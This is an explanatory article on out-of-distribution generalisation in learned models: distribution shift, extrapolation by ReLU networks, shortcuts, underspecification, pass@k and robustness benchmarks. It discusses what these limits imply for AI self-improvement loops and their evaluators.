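# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned systems and what its limits mean for AI self-improvement

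## What out-of-distribution means, and how a self-improvement loop works

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a learned model to give correct outputs on inputs that differ from its training examples. A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A training procedure sets those numbers so that the function reproduces a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels or passages of text with the word that follows. Such models can be very accurate on new examples of the same kind, but their accuracy often falls on other kinds of input, sometimes to zero, even though the outputs look just as confident.

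In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea's later history. Eliezer Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as growth in a system's capacity to improve, as well as in its performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. Current AI systems that help improve themselves rarely have such proofs. They rely on learned models to propose changes, and often to judge them, and the most valuable changes are likely to be absent from past data. How far self-improvement can go therefore depends partly on how learned models perform on unfamiliar data.

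### Training distribution, shift and support

Theory treats the training examples as random draws from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), an input and its correct output. This is the training distribution. Training looks for a model f that makes the average loss on the n examples small,

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss is a number that grows with the error. People who use the model care about something else, the expected loss on examples still to come. Past examples, even ones held back from training, are a guide to that expectation only if the new examples come from the same distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes this as the default assumption and then lists the ways in which it breaks. An input or task is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training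 data, and distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one on which the model is used.

The joint probability p(x, y) can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and each of the usual kinds of shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the right answer for each input does not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same as before. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), changes. The same fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another, so a translation system that is correct in one region is wrong in the other.

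Generalising to a new distribution requires some assumption about what stays fixed. The textbook gives the example of a world in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No algorithm could detect this change from unlabelled images, because they are indistinguishable from the old ones.

The standard correction for pure covariate shift is to weight each training example by the ratio p_use(x)/p_train(x). If cartoons make up 1% of the training images and 50% of the images in use, each cartoon should count fifty times. This correction fails for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. A distribution's support is the set of inputs (or outputs) to which it gives probability above zero. Where p_train(x) is zero and p_use(x) is not, the weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The textbook describes a start-up that wanted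 a blood test for a disease of older men. It took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students, and a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Reweighting could not fix this, because the data included no healthy older men, the group it was most important for the test to recognise.

With language models, it is hard even to establish that something is out of distribution, because their training text covers so much of what people have written. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a toy case. It trains a model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then puts one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. The kind of shift is therefore known, and its size can be adjusted. People outside the company that makes a commercial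 model usually can't be so sure what is out of distribution for it.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and recombination

A model's inputs can differ from its training data in several ways, and fitting a curve illustrates two of them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small neural networks to y = x² using only values of x between −3 and 3, then tested them on values from −6 to 6. The test covered both interpolation, which is predicting between training points, and extrapolation, which is predicting outside the training interval.

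One version of the networks used ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. A sum of such units is a chain of straight segments, which can follow the parabola closely inside the interval. With twelve units, going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so nearly all the gain came from placing the bends better. Past x = 3 there are no data to call for another bend, so the last segment continues in a straight line. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. The shortfall is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 0 at x = 3, 9 at x = 6, and 9,409 at x = 100.

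ReLU networks generally extrapolate in straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation error as the expected loss on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. They proved that, in the idealised limit of infinite width, the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with finite networks, the outputs became linear almost immediately outside the training data. Other designs extrapolate differently. With sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, the parabola network of Rocha and colleagues flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Larger networks with many inputs often drift towards the single constant that best fits the training data.

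Extrapolation succeeds in some cases. A ReLU network that learns |x| from an interval around zero remains correct arbitrarily far outside that interval, because the function consists of two straight lines. Rocha and colleagues distinguish two conditions for this success. The network must be able to represent the true rule exactly, and the data must determine which of the rules it can represent is the true one. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets the first condition, but a network trained on only three of the teeth will not produce the other forty-seven, because three teeth do not determine the rest.

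It is obvious what counts as "between" the data on a line, but not in the high-dimensional spaces used to represent images and text. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the natural definition, that a new point interpolates if it lies within the convex hull of the training set (the smallest convex shape that contains every training point). The paper shows that this almost never happens above about a hundred dimensions. By that standard every image classifier extrapolates all the time, including on the test images it gets right. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) replied that most test samples do fall inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer, which holds its final internal description of the input. The paper also found that closeness to the training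 data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, so for realistic inputs, distance from the training data seems a more useful guide than a boundary between inside and outside.

Data can also be out of distribution because it combines familiar parts in new ways, which is called recombination. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, trained a network to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of their positions, sizes and colours. In training, one shape kept its standard form while the other varied, so each shape appeared in all its variants, but the two almost never departed from the standard at once. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.948 on the training distribution (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) and −0.500 on a test distribution covering all combinations. A network with a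 built-in rule for overlaying two separately drawn shapes scored 0.957 and 0.951. Formally, the training and test distributions have the same support for each part alone but different supports for the parts together. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, apply the same definition to reasoning in language models, where the training data might include problems with one requirement and problems with another, but none with both.

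### The self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop has four steps. The system generates a candidate change, which may be an answer to learn from, a batch of training data or an edit to its own code. It evaluates the candidate, selects what to keep, and updates itself or its successor accordingly. The next round starts from the result. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word "improver" for the mechanism that carries out these steps, and write a round as

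X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾),

where X is the thing under improvement, Φ the feedback and I the improver. X can be a single answer, the model's numbers, the environment in which the system practises, or the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that turn it into an agent. X can also be the improver, and then the loop is recursive in Yudkowsky's sense.

*Hyperagents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent receives the task of improving itself, and the improved agent then makes the next change. The loop depends on the evaluation and self-improvement both requiring coding skill, so an agent that scores better is plausibly also better at improving itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not have this advantage in the next round.

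Unfamiliar material enters the loop at generation, where the model has to produce something it has never produced before, or has produced only rarely, because a candidate that repeats earlier ones changes nothing. The evaluator then has to score the new candidate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a verifier, which checks correctness with a guarantee, from a judge, a learned or prompted evaluator without one. A verifier such as a proof checker applies the same rules to an unusual proof as to a routine one, but a learned judge has its own training distribution, and a truly new candidate is covariate shift for it. Evaluators vary widely in reliability, and the demonstrated gains from loops vary with them. Selection adds nothing new, but it passes on the evaluator's mistakes. After the update, the changed system has to work on tasks it has not yet seen,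 including the next round of improvement. Liu and colleagues stress that a gain in one round guarantees neither a gain in the next nor a better improver.

Running the loop also causes distribution shift. The textbook chapter gives the example of a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in trainers default. The lender starts making loans based on footwear, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords. In a self-improvement loop, each update likewise changes the distribution of the next candidates, so an evaluator that was accurate for early candidates may not be accurate for later ones.

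### Measuring what a model can generate

A loop can only keep what the system generates, so it matters how often a model produces a correct answer at all. The comparison usually starts from a base model, which is the model before the further training under discussion. One important kind of further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, the model samples answers to a problem, and an automatic check gives a fixed reward to the correct ones and zero to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded answers more probable.

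The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

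pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k samples that contain only failures. Take n = 64, c = 1 and k = 8. Of the C(64, 8) handfuls, C(63, 8) miss the one correct sample, and the ratio is 56/64, so pass@8 is 12.5%. That is what common sense suggests: eight draws out of sixty-four have an 8 in 64 chance of including the good one. The tempting shortcut, to estimate the single-sample success rate as 1/64 and compute 1 − (1 − 1/64)⁸, gives 11.8%. It is too low on average, and the authors prove that their own formula has no such bias.

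The formula needs independent samples and an n that is reasonably large compared with k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. It can also miss rare successes. If the true success rate is one in a thousand, all 64 samples will fail about 94% of the time, and the estimate will be zero for every k, as it would be for a problem the model could never solve. A model's capability boundary, the set of problems it solves at least once, is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of samples.

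Pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the correct sample, which matters for the loop. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 77.5% when the tests chose among them, and 44.5% when the choice was the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The extra samples could therefore add about 40 percentage points, but choosing by the model's own probabilities gained only about 7 of them, and the rest depended on an outside check.

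### Bounded and open-ended improvement

In their July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu base their main distinction on how the evaluator behaves over time. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker. It converges, and an outsider can measure its progress. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery used to improve it. It has no fixed external evaluator, and in principle it need not converge.

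A bounded loop may meet any amount of covariate shift, but its criteria for "better" stay fixed. An open-ended loop also creates concept shift by changing its own criteria, so a candidate that counted as a failure last month may count as a success this month. The old criteria cannot be relied on to show whether the new ones are an improvement, and judging the new criteria by their own standard would not be impartial.

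Nearly all of the surveyed papers study bounded loops, in which an automatic signal scores the candidates while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Few study closed loops that also rewrite their own evaluator. That may partly reflect what gets published, since the survey covers work inside the leading companies only where they have released it. At one of those companies, Anthropic, AI was reportedly writing more than 80% of the merged code by May 2026.

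## Why learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs

A model's low error on its training distribution limits its error on a different distribution only if the two distributions are related in some way. The best-known theorem on the subject describes this relationship using two quantities, and users can normally measure only one of them in advance.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner that chooses from a set H of rules, each of which labels every input 0 or 1. Write ε_train(h) for the probability that rule h gives a wrong label on the training distribution, and ε_use(h) for the same probability on the distribution in use. Then for every rule h in H,

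ε_use(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d(p_train, p_use) + λ.

Training reduces the first term on the right, which users can measure on held-out data. The divergence d compares the training inputs with the inputs in use, without using their labels. For any two rules in H, we can compare how often they disagree on each set of inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those two frequencies across all pairs of rules. Users can therefore estimate d from unlabelled samples, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger divergence.

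The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_train plus ε_use, that any single rule in H achieves. It accounts for concept shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, d is zero, but a rule that was wrong on a share e of the images is now wrong on 1 − e of them. The two errors add up to 1 for every rule, so λ is 1. Measuring λ usually requires some labelled data from the new distribution, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, but a bound is needed because such data is scarce.

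To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often in use than in training. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

If the training error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and λ is 3%, the error in use cannot exceed 10%. This holds for whichever rule training returns. Estimating d from finite samples adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow. When the supports do not overlap, the guarantee usually disappears, because a rich set H then contains two rules that agree on every training input and disagree on every input in use. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound is at least 1 and every rule satisfies it. One of those two rules might be h*, and no amount of training data would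 distinguish it from the other.

A model can still do well on new inputs when the bound is vacuous. For example, the ReLU network that learns |x| near zero is also correct everywhere else. A smaller H can also reduce the divergence, because it contains fewer pairs of rules that could disagree on the new inputs. But it is less likely to contain a good rule, so λ may rise.

### No free lunch

If the data do not determine the labels of new inputs, something in the learner has to. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. The learner is given data on whether six of them are tasty, and four labellings of the other two are consistent with those data. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds under one labelling,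 right about one kind under two, and wrong about both under one. Its average error over the four labellings is therefore one half. An algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data has the same average error.

Wolpert, who published theorems of this type in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because giving every labelling equal weight assumes that each unseen bowl is a coin toss whatever the data, which makes learning impossible. They accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging: for any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

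Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. It generalises where that preference matches the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product, which measures how closely the algorithm is aligned with the functions that are actually likely given the data.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias toward rules with short descriptions suits nearly every problem of interest. They give an algorithm that, under reasonable assumptions, does well on every problem whose answers have compressible structure. This seems a good reply to the pessimistic version of no free lunch, since the world appears to be full of such structure. It is less reassuring about distribution shift, because the shortest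 rule that fits the training data may hold only for that data.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but relies on a feature that stops working elsewhere. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Coloured MNIST in which the strength of the shortcut is known. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time, both in training and at test. To create the shortcut, they coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another, and 10% at test.

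Across the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour alone is right in 0.85 × 0.25, or 21%, of all training images, and shape alone is right in 0.75 × 0.15, or 11%. A learner that minimises average error should therefore follow colour whenever the two conflict, which means ignoring shape. This rule would score 85% in training and 10% at test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while one that received greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The ordinary network minimised average training error, as it was trained to do. More images from the same two environments would not have changed the outcome, because colour would still have been the better predictor.

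The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is uninformative here, even though every combination of shape, colour and label occurs in both training and test. If each image is reduced to its shape and colour, the two features indicate different labels on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so half the divergence is 0.375. The best joint rule follows shape, with an error of 0.25 in both training and test, so λ = 0.5. For the colour rule, the bound on test error is 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. For the shape rule, the bound is 1.125, even though that rule's error does not rise at test.

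Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, relies on colour being more reliable in one training environment than in the other. It adds a penalty if the best way to use the model's internal features differs between environments. The method scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, but later work found it fragile. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports variants of Coloured MNIST on which the practical form of the method fails. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing a different coloured data set into environments, and the method never beat ordinary training. Removing the colour worked perfectly, but that requires a person who already knows that colour is the problem.

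Models learn the shortcut in Coloured MNIST because it is more accurate, but they can also learn a shortcut because it is simpler. A large green area is easier to detect than a cow, and it gives the same answer in most photographs of cows. In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is a million times its cause, and a second feature is a million times the label. A model needs a weight of a million to predict the label from its cause, but only about a millionth to predict it from the second feature. When a model has more weights than training examples, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) tends towards solutions with small weights, so the model is likely to rely on the second feature, even though that feature's relation to the label changes between environments.

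### Underspecification

Training may return a wrong rule even when the right one fits the training distribution as well as any other. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights.

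D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is epidemic forecasting. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two curves start out the same. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

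Models that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. Using the UK Biobank, a large British health database, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. The models differed only in which variant represented each cluster of near-duplicates. All were about equally accurate on British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so a model's accuracy on the British group was almost useless for predicting how it would rank on the non-British group. In a theoretical analysis of random networks, a small shift in the inputs tripled the error of one network but barely affected another that had been equally accurate before the shift.

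In a self-improvement loop, two candidates with the same score on familiar tasks may behave very differently on the next round's tasks, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs deliberately changed in some relevant way. These tests help only if their designer has thought of the right change.

### Straight lines and convex hulls

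Some inductive biases, such as the straight-line extrapolation of ReLU networks, come from the network's design. Along a ray from the origin, the signal into each unit rises or falls steadily, so past some point every unit is either permanently off or permanently linear, and their sum is linear too. This argument doesn't give the distance at which the line begins, but Xu and colleagues' theorem shows that the slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

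In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots outside the training range. The networks extrapolated linear functions correctly when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one input constant in training or allowed some inputs only one sign. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training data lacks some combinations of features and so doesn't meet the condition for correct extrapolation.

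Other designs have other biases, and they have extrapolated well where the designer built in part of the answer. Networks built from units with a particular curve extrapolate that curve well and other curves badly. Graph neural networks apply one small network repeatedly across the nodes and links of a graph. They handled larger graphs than they had trained on when their architecture already contained the non-linear steps that the task required.

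In high dimensions, the convex-hull definition that Balestriero and colleagues use counts far more inputs as extrapolation than Xu and colleagues' definition by support. For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the old ones only once there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional body is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 99.4% of the volume, so nearly every new point lies beyond the others in some direction.

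Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with ten randomly chosen features, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty.

Under this definition, "extrapolation" no longer works as a warning. A new photograph of a cat and a cartoon of one are both outside the hull, but only the cartoon may be outside the support. Bonnasse-Gahot's reply depends on compressing a network's 128 final features to between four and eight dimensions, and compression can mislead. No corner of a hypercube lies in the hull of the others, but when Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to reduce the corners to two dimensions, the resulting maps no longer showed this. Both sides agree that hull membership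 is a poor guide to accuracy, so it seems best to keep "extrapolation" for inputs outside the support.

### A model that contains the right rule and learns another

Even a model general enough to represent the right rule along with all the others can have these problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show why in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Their task is to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

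The study compares a chain-of-thought model with a recursive model. The chain-of-thought model writes every intermediate step into one growing transcript and takes the whole transcript as input for each new token. The recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer, so when it squares 4 as one step of a calculation, it has no access to the rest. Both use essentially the same small network, with six layers and about 10.7 million parameters, and train on the same worked solutions.

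The theory concerns an idealised learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the training data. If the true rule takes L bits to describe and there are n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's error on new examples from the training distribution is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate any recursive model with a description longer by at most a constant factor plus a constant. Generality therefore adds little to what must be learned, as long as the distribution stays the same. Even making a finite class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description needed to specify one rule.

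The main theorem applies when some rule that uses the whole transcript fits the training data and is strictly shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. In that case, the learner answers at least one training subproblem correctly inside its transcript but gives a different answer when that subproblem stands alone. Otherwise, applying the short rule to each subproblem alone would still fit all the data. It would then count as a rule that uses only the subproblem and would be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction. The learner could have represented the true rule, but its preference for simplicity led it to the shortcut.

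In the first set of shift experiments, the models trained on solutions of up to 595 tokens and then had to solve longer ones.

| Length of solution, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Chain of thought, % correct | Recursive, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (as in training) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| more than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

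Guessing a digit at random would be right 10% of the time. The recursive model did worse on the longest solutions partly because some individual subproblems were longer than any in training. Without those cases, its accuracy was 85.0%.

Yang and colleagues tested what the chain-of-thought model had learned by building shortcuts into the training data. In one construction, a deeply nested expression has the value z, and the program raises z to the fourth power, then adds a number chosen so that the final answer is z again. If z is 3, the fourth power ends in 1 and the added number is 2. A model can get every training example right by copying z from earlier in the transcript. In the test, the added number is random. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were copies of z. The recursive model, which never receives z at that step, scored 87.3%.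 Across six such constructions, with 300 test expressions each, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

The guarantee for the recursive model covers only subproblems that were in its training data, though they can appear within new problems. Context isolation is an inductive bias, and using it requires knowing what to hide. It suits these expressions because the experimenters generated the data so that the surrounding text is irrelevant to each subproblem. In a task whose parts depend on one another, it would remove information that the model needs.

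### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

The main reply to these arguments is that leading models no longer learn from narrow data. Pretraining, the initial training on a very large and varied collection of text or images, makes many inputs familiar that would have been OOD for an earlier model. The theory partly supports this reply. More overlap between training and use can lower the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound. Varied data can also include photographs of camels on grass, which supply the combinations that Xu and colleagues found missing. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that ordinary error minimisation can find a rule that holds in every environment, if a perfect rule exists and the data come from enough environments.

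Extra data remove a shortcut only if they include cases where the shortcut fails. With enough examples, Yang and colleagues' chain-of-thought model became nearly perfect on the training distribution, but a model that accurate still collapsed on longer solutions. More varied data help, but whoever chooses the data has to know, or happen to guess, which kinds of variety are needed.

Underspecification also remains after large-scale pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of a standard image classifier, trained only on ImageNet, with 30 copies of a larger one that all started from the same model, pretrained on some 300 million images. The pretrained copies had higher held-out accuracy, 86.2% against 75.9%, and accuracy was almost identical within each group. Both groups were still underspecified in ways that affected their behaviour under distribution shift. These are image models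 from 2020, and the size of the effect may well differ in current systems. But pretraining can settle the choice between two rules only if its data contain inputs on which the rules give different outputs, or if its inductive bias happens to favour the right one.

Pretraining also cannot supply answers that nobody has found yet. It can teach a model a great deal about how earlier training methods or proofs turned out, and this knowledge may apply to a new proposal that resembles them closely enough. When it does not apply, the model's assessment depends on its inductive bias, and only trying the proposal can show whether that bias was right.

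## How failures under distribution shift are measured

Researchers usually measure failure under distribution shift by keeping a trained model fixed and changing the test data. What a fall in accuracy means depends on what they changed and how much they know about the change.

### New, corrupted and held-out test sets

Models should score the same on a second test set collected by the same method as the first. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 images. The photographs came from the same website as the original ImageNet and from about the same years, and workers hired on the same platform checked the labels under the same instructions. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress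 in the field.

Chance in drawing the images could explain only about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. If a decade of tuning models on the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. The experiment shows how sensitive the models were to a shift that nobody intended, but it can't identify what had changed in the images.

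With artificial damage, the change is known exactly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, they add up a model's error rates E over the severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network:

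CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. The later network ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that first subtracts each network's clean error, and on that measure robustness had barely changed between the two generations. The newer networks were better at recognising images in general, which also helped with damaged ones.

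A model's robustness to artificially damaged images is weak evidence of its robustness to natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and often found little or no transfer from the first kind of robustness to the second.

A third kind of test holds out a whole domain, meaning a source of data such as a hospital or a style of drawing. The WILDS benchmark does this with data from real applications. In one of its tasks, models learn from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013, classify images from 2016 to 2018, and are scored on the region where they do worst.

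*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares training methods on held-out domains. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each divided into several domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time and trained on the rest, for a total of 45,900 networks. Eight of the nine methods were designed to cope with new domains, and the ninth was ordinary training. With equal tuning, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains, compared with 67.2% for the best of the eight and 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three rules used to choose settings.

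The choice of settings greatly affected results on Coloured MNIST, the data set with the colour shortcut. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the training environments, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, both close to guessing. When they chose them using images from the hidden environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. So the method has an advantage, but finding the settings that produce it took information about the new distribution, which users generally don't have in advance.

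Even a domain held out from training may not be entirely new to the model. Most DomainBed networks start from pretrained weights, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the protocol's definition of an unseen domain does not account for what the model may have learned in pretraining.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The models that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy in a regular pattern, which later work also found on other datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often formed a nearly straight line. The fit (R²) was 0.997 for a re-collected set of small images and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite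 task. Simple methods such as logistic regression lay on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

This is much more orderly than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues implies, since the bound only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. Where accuracies follow this line, a self-improvement loop could choose candidates by their scores on familiar tasks and expect gains on the shifted ones too. But the line fails on a WILDS task for finding tumours in tissue images from an unseen hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

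The line also gives a fairer measure of robustness than the raw drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' fitted line is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, in percentage points. Take two imaginary models from Taori and colleagues' paper. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. The line predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7. B is still the more accurate model on both tests, but it does worse under the shift than its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. (The prediction for B is itself an extrapolation, because no model behind the fitted line scored above 83%.) For the best real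 model, the line predicts 71.8% and the actual score was 72.2%.

Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and the gains were small. Three of the best models were 1 to 2 points above the line, while another, trained on the same 300 million images as one of the three, was slightly below it. A high ρ also doesn't always mean better accuracy on shifted data. Some models trained to resist deliberate attacks were 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames, but 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than comparable models without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a technique changes accuracy on shifted data, which they call relative robustness.

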